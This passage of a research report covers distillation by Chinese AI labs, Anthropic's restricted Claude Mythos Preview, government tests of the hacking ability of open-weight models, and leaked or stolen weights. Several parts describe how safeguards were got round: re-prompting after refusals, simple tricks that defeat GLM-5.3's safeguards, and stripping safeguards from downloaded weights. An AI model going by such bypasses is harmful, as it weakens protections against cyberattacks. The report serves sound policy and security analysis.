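In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was a crucial reason for the strength of Chinese models. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could make a real difference, since his own team had used 20 billion tokens of sample answers for Olmo 3. But a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, so learning to use them is itself a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate its own answers, and the developer must still pay for that compute.

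The September figures weaken the part of his argument that relies on quantity. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 26% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model. This approaches the scale at which Gudibande and colleagues thought a broad copy might become possible. The useful amount was probably much smaller, because programming assistants often resend the whole conversation with each request, so the same text can be counted many times, and because Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work.

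Distillation appeals to these companies mainly because they are short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The companies may also be short of good data. Xu, who had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, rejects the common belief that China has a data advantage in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026). Buying a closed model's answers lets these companies benefit from its developer's chips and training data.

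Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a good deal of work on skills Claude was unusually good at, such as multi-step programming. It cannot replace a strong base model, and these companies have shown that they can pretrain and do reinforcement learning themselves. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saves them.

### Government responses

American intelligence and security agencies take a stronger view. In September the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of their strategy. They also call DeepSeek's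 published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

The warning says DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and given the wrong dates. As it stands, the list does not show that distillation produced the original R1.

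The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it.

The US government had issued a memo on distillation earlier in the year. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) interprets it as an attempt to keep foreign access to leading models on terms that suit the United States. According to a summary by the blog bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert warned in May that bills in Congress and an executive order were targeting American companies that build on Chinese models. He expected academics and small Western laboratories to suffer most, while the Chinese companies carried on. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has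 threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models.

### What secret weights protect when answers are on sale

A developer that sells a model's answers but withholds its weights still keeps competitors from running the model itself, with all its knowledge and at whatever scale they can afford. It can also refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Keeping a particular skill exclusive is much harder. Competitors with a good base model and enough of the teacher's output can train a student to acquire the skill within weeks, and if they publish the student's weights, everyone else gets the skill too.

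Safeguards do not pass to the student along with the skill. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that distilled models in its own research became more useful for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, even when the training examples contained little about those subjects, because their general reasoning had improved. The 2023 experiments found no such effect, but those students had learned from chat answers, not from long reasoning.

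Developers can train their models to refuse questions in the areas that worry them most. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's strongest generally available model, Claude Fable, but gave up because the safeguards made the results poor. It says Zhipu then turned to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu judged weaker. One company's refusals therefore protect a skill only if its competitors' models refuse as well.

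Limiting who can use a model goes further, because distillation requires access. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations, though it might have missed some. Meanwhile, people were copying its public models on a huge scale. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that restricted access will slow the spread of such capabilities but not stop it, because other developers can train comparable models themselves. In terms of Commey's model, restricting access blocks only one way to obtain a substitute.

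With this protection, the developer loses most of its customers. Lambert thinks no leading company will stop selling direct access to its models, because the business depends on it. The protection also lasts only while the withheld model is clearly better than the ones on sale. *TraceForge* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as its teacher because the terms allow it. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now good enough as teachers that there is much less need for Claude or GPT.

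## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld to give defenders time

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at breaking into computers, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI had hoped to gain time in a similar way with GPT-2 but found little sign of misuse, whereas criminals and spies already attack computers every day. Government testers have since run rival models through the same simulated attacks, so the length of the defenders' head start is unusually well documented.

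### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, such as a program writing more data into memory than it has set aside. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of it. Finding a vulnerability mostly means reading code closely, while building an exploit means working out exactly what will make the program do something its authors never intended, often by combining several flaws. Security people call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's makers do not know about it, because the makers have had no days to fix it.

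Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported the company's claims. Claude Opus 4.6, its last public release, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Mythos Preview had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that took complete control of a machine. In one test, it reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a working demonstration exploit on the first attempt 83.1% of the time.

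More than 40 organisations received access. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined a programme called Project Glasswing to scan their own code and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so there is no cancelled release date to measure a delay from. Anthropic still hoped to sell models this capable eventually, after testing new safeguards on its weaker Opus models.

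Graham also forecast that other AI companies would release models with similar powers within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. The same article reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which suggests that at least one competitor would need less than six months. In June, Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), forecast that his company would probably have an open-weight rival to Anthropic's Fable model before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

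### GPT-5.5 after three weeks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023, evaluated Mythos Preview in April and had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the end of the month. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest set of short hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. One puzzle required working out how a finished program functions. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need 12 hours.

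AISI also ran both models through The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be luck.

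On these figures the head start over OpenAI lasted 23 days, but they understate Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 because some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that this version came from partway through development and that Glasswing's members received a much stronger one in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes AISI's May report on a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

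Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). The ranges are wide, but the difference suggests that in late April Anthropic's partners had a model about four months ahead of the one available to OpenAI's customers.

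Mythos Preview lost that advantage before the end of summer. In late July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. By October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 171 on Epoch's index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Graham's minimum of six months was therefore too long for the strongest competitor.

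Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Its hacking scores were only modestly higher than those of Mythos Preview. The launch did not make the model available to everyone. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the US administration was still debating how to release Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

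Ordinary customers could use models of comparable capability, but with safeguards. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra at 171 on Epoch's index, six points above Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April. But a model with safeguards may refuse to help with an attack, and its developer can close the attacker's account. AISI and CAISI had to have these safeguards switched off to measure what American models could do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 were therefore less useful to an attacker than unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, even where their scores were as high. An attacker using an open-weight model can avoid these limits, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

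### AISI's measurement of the open-weight lag

In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of this lag. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

The main comparison used 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking ciphers. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it. Of the 70, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In the longer test, The Last Ones, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

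| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

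AISI put the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. It had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI separately reached a similar result, judging on 8 July that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was about the same as Opus 4.6's.

The open models were also cheaper. On short tasks that both models could solve every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real cost of computing may differ. Even so, at these prices, one such run against each of a thousand targets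 would cost about $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with V4-Pro.

Safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. It trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, because it has fewer simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls on them lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long job. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger lag on the long test as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface and still generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his view deserves some caution, but the pattern fits what Gudibande and colleagues found when they trained models to imitate ChatGPT.

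The comparison's largest limitation is that its closed models all came out in or before February 2026. In April, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps it had ever recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat those jumps. The four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 therefore did not show how long it would take anyone to release an open model that matched Mythos Preview.

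### Kimi K3 falls short

Moonshot made the first attempt. On 16 July it announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights within days. Moonshot said K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described K3's hacking ability differently.

The two institutes relied mostly on ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to turn it into an attack in stages. It might first make the program crash, then read and write parts of memory that should be off limits, then take over the order in which instructions run. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run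 any program on the victim's machine. A model's score is the average share of the stages it reached.

The Decoder gives more exact scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% on average for the leading American models. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models achieved it on 20. This difference matters more than the gap in average scores, because an attacker who can only crash a browser does not gain access to the system.

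K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if given a way in. The simulation is easier than a real network because nobody is defending it, setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker, and its builders made sure the attack can be completed. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

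Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. Still, K3 was close to the best models on general tests but far behind on exploits, which is some evidence that hacking ability does not spread at the same speed as other abilities.

### GLM-5.3 comes close

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and would meanwhile give access to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was weaker at building attacks.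 eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it completed 130 tasks in six hours on ExploitGym, another test of exploits, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Open models' scores on ExploitBench were rising quickly.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open, June 2026 | 24.4% | The Decoder |
| Kimi K3 | Open, July 2026 | 32.2% | The Decoder |
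| GLM-5.3 | Open, August 2026 | 54.4% | eWeek |
| Leading American models, average | Closed | 76.2% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed, June 2026 | 78.0% | eWeek |

Z.ai reported the GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scores at its launch, and the two institutes reported the others, so small differences between them mean little. But the best score from an open model more than doubled in about two months.

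Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, a little over four and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A month later, Anthropic declared the head start over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company had limited Mythos Preview so that defenders could get ahead of "similarly capable models", and that those models "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks never worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on.

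Anthropic has an interest in portraying a free Chinese competitor as dangerous, and other measurements put GLM-5.3 slightly lower. The security company Irregular ran the model through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), a trade press summary of Anthropic's own tests, also describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview, not equal to it.

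Epoch AI's October figures give the most direct comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GLM-5.3 at 160 on the hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Mythos Preview is at 165. They conclude that the best open model trailed the closed ones by six to seven months, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

This looks longer than AISI's four to seven months because Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counted back from each open model's release. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, so by AISI's method it lagged GPT-5.4 by between five and six months. Epoch's method suits defenders who want to know how old a threat is today, and AISI's suits anyone trying to predict when the next one will appear.

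### Moonshot cuts its own model's skills

In October, Moonshot faced the decision that Anthropic had faced in April. Because it planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could not rely on restricting access, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data instead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for the older K3.

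The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, five-sixths of the gain it would have made without them. Most of the improvement seems to have come with better general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone could get back about half of the lost points by using a competitor's free model.

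Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By December it was the leading open-weight model on general tests, 93 days behind the closed models by Raschka's count. Moonshot says the model remains behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was comparing K3.1 Pro with October's closed models, which were well ahead of Mythos Preview.

Whether any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by early December depends on how strictly one defines a match. GLM-5.3 was five points behind it on Epoch's index, about the distance between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash may well have closed that gap, since both scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test, but Mythos Preview has no published score on that test. The safest reading is that a near-substitute was free to download after less than five months, and that a full one either already exists or is very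 close. Tang's forecast of an open rival by the end of the year was good.

### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI looked for independent signs of this in public vulnerability records. At 21 large organisations, the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected further rises because vulnerabilities take a while to appear in the records.

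Several members described the work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this class, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which protects websites, valued the model's ability to show how several minor bugs could be combined into a serious attack, because they could then see which minor bugs to fix first.

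It is harder to say how much of this required Mythos Preview. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, but a defender with enough cheap models can check a lot of code.

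The best evidence of a modest gain comes from curl, a data transfer program that many other programs rely on. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI scanners. But curl's maintainers had already used several of those scanners, which made it the kind of project least likely to benefit. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's real advantage in finding flaws was probably that it wasted less of people's time, because it can often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it.

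Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. A published fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build attacks on six successive versions for about $1,000 each. The attacks could copy files from the computer of a Firefox user who visited the attacker's website. In this case, users would have been exposed for a time even if the maintainer had fixed every flaw promptly, and an attacker did not need a model that could find new vulnerabilities.

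The public numbers also don't show who got to look for flaws. Most of the named members of Glasswing were among the largest technology companies in the world. The $4 million for open-source groups helped some others, but a small security team or a volunteer with a popular program generally had no access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended its release of GLM-5.3 by arguing that open-source developers and small teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux.

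Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, made the same complaint from the defenders' side in June. Before GLM-5.2, anyone who wanted an AI agent to carry out a long attack had to use a company's service, where the company might notice. GLM-5.2 let attackers work unseen, while the American authorities and Anthropic kept most defenders from using the best model available. Commey's argument that withholding can delay defenders longer than skilled attackers fits this period fairly well. A big bank inside Glasswing had several months' lead over criminals, but a volunteer maintainer outside it got a near-equivalent model on the same day the criminals did.

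### Whether the danger was exaggerated

Some sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was a leap, because GPT-5.5 scored about the same on many tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's reply was partly about the two versions and partly about the tests. Both models scored close to the maximum on several early tests, so the scores could not show which was better. Anthropic had the same problem in April, when no public test of exploits was hard enough for its model. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, harder tests that appeared soon afterwards. Those results settle the argument about building exploits in Anthropic's favour, but the sceptics have the better case on finding vulnerabilities, for the reasons that curl and AISLE suggest.

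Nathan Lambert accepted the leap in capability but doubted that releasing the model would have done much harm. He argued in early autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He reckoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. A researcher had lent support to this view in June, telling Axios that many of the AI-written exploits in real attacks were not very good and that few criminals had the skill to use the models at scale.

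The comparison has a weakness, though, because GLM-5.3 arrived after large companies had spent more than four months repairing their software with a stronger model. A quiet September might mean that the danger was always small or that the repairs had worked, and nobody can test what would have happened in April without them. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

Lambert became less sure within weeks. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people had started calling "Black October", including flaws in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. Emergency response teams were struggling to keep up. Lambert still held to most of his view, since a working defence would also produce a rush of disclosures and repairs, but he wrote that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the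 wrong word for a period of expensive, forced change.

The October wave cannot be attributed to open-weight models. Defenders and attackers were both using AI to search for flaws, closed models had also improved, and a disclosure does not show which model, if any, found the bug. The wave does show that repairs were far from finished when the head start ended. Well-resourced companies were able to find thousands of flaws in five months, but that was too little time for everyone who runs their software to install the fixes.

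## Leaked and stolen weights

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because nobody else had its weights. Once somebody leaks or steals a model's weights, its developer has no practical control over the people who hold a copy. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and those of a Mistral model in 2024.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it and agreed to a non-commercial licence. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

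On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the files on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. One programmer copied everything to a commercial storage service in 90 minutes and changed Meta's own download script to fetch the files from there.

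Other people were building on LLaMA within weeks. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Stanford's Alpaca, the cheap imitation of ChatGPT, came out three days later, and a team led by Berkeley researchers released a stronger imitation called Vicuna at the end of the month. Academics could apply to Meta for LLaMA, so Alpaca and Vicuna did not depend on the leak, but the leak let far more people use the results. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, and anyone with the leaked files could add these differences to them to recover Vicuna.

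On 6 June, three months after the files began circulating, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes their complaint that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". In July, about four and a half months after the leak, Meta itself let almost anyone download a stronger successor, Llama 2.

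### The Mistral leak and the lack of later cases

In January 2024 a model of unknown origin called Miqu appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 and considered it old. The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning that its weights had fewer digits to save memory. Even so, The Decoder reported that early testers mostly found it at least as good as Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model. The copy carried a hidden watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak but could not stop anyone from running the model.

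Mistral lost control of a model's weights through a customer it trusted, and LLaMA probably leaked through one of the people Meta had approved for access. Commey's model of a head start for defenders leaves out leaks by the chosen recipients. Anthropic reduced this risk with Mythos Preview by letting outside organisations use the model through a service, so they had no weights to leak.

No theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been made public. The closest known case is from April 2026, when a group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member's contract work for Anthropic helped the group get in. The group did not get the weights.

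The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that developers had no general duty to tell the public about containment failures. The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

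### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the exact model immediately, while a team that follows a published recipe has to pay for training, wait for it to finish and accept a model that differs from the original. The developer's test results, including those that show unusual strengths, also apply to the stolen copy. The thief avoids having to guess at details missing from the recipe, which Connor Leahy had to do when he tried to reproduce GPT-2.

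According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things, the compute to run the model and its architecture. RAND put the compute at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights file, because the dimensions of the weight tables depend on how wide the layers are.

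Weights also carry the benefit of training data that outsiders cannot buy. If private data explains much of the success of IsoDDE, Isomorphic's unpublished drug-design system, a thief with its weights would get that benefit without seeing the data, while a rival with only the algorithm would not.

A stolen model is also a better teacher for distillation than one available only through a commercial service. Someone with the weights can see the probabilities and full reasoning that such services hide, and can generate as many answers as their chips allow without risking an account ban.

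### What a thief still lacks

The thief needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. That would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, with no room left for the text the model is working on. Moonshot reportedly recommends at least 64 AI chips. At October 2026 prices, 64 H100s would rent for about $175 an hour, or $128,000 a month.

Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government or a large company could easily get even 64 chips, but most individuals and many criminals could not. Serving many users would take far more.

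The stolen file also stays as it was on the day of the theft. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had to break in again to get Mythos 5 in June. The thief does not get what the developer has built around the model, such as the software that lets it use tools and keep working on a task for hours.

Someone who steals a model's weights may learn little about how to make the next model. Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to train them, but they do not include a record of the training data or the failed experiments. A company that had stolen GPT-3 in 2020 would have had a very good model for its time, but not the practical experience that Cottier found teams needed to train another.

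### Stealing the method instead

Weights lose value as better models appear, while a good training method can improve every model its owner trains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

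The same report says that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three a year. A company that stole a year's worth of these improvements could train a model that would otherwise cost it $190 million for about $63 million, saving $127 million. Stealing the finished weights would save the whole $190 million, but only once. The stolen methods would save another $127 million on a second model of the same size, unless the company had discovered or read about them by then.

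Stolen methods are worth much less to someone who cannot afford the remaining $63 million. A small group would usually gain more from model weights it could run. Some methods are cheap to use, though, especially those for improving a finished model, and a small team could apply them to an open-weight model. Like the rich company, the Soviet Union could use the plutonium bomb design it obtained, but it still had to produce the plutonium.

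Methods can also lose their value quickly. DeepSeek published a way of training reasoning models 130 days after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, so anyone who stole OpenAI's method in between would have had only a few months to benefit from it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think methods are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and put them into code. Someone could give away an important idea in a short conversation. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that in early 2023 an intruder stole details of the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where its employees discussed their work. The public did not find out until the following year.

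Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest level of protection for methods includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work on those methods, and on-site living quarters. Developers may reasonably decide that these measures would do them more harm, through lost research, than a theft would. The report allows for a company to protect its weights against state agencies but its methods only against ordinary professional hackers.

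### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, with rough upper limits for each class. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
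| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Disloyal employees are in the third class despite having far less money, because they already have access. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 fourth-class operations a year. The fifth class covers only the few operations that matter most to those countries. Stopping fifth-class operations requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.

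In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Claims to have reached SL4 or SL5 are therefore hard to assess.

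The main difficulty is that developers want to sell access to their models. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights. He contrasted this with cryptographic keys, which have withstood decades of testing. He also thought that Security Level 5 (SL5) would disrupt a company less than critics feared, because most employees do not need direct access to the weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has proposed a national effort to reach that level.

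Developers do not generally publish ratings on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the companies' levels were not publicly stated anywhere and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail RAND's benchmark for SL2. Anthropic, which has its own scale, announced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, aimed at criminal groups and similar attackers but not at states determined to target the company.

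### An early theft and a late one

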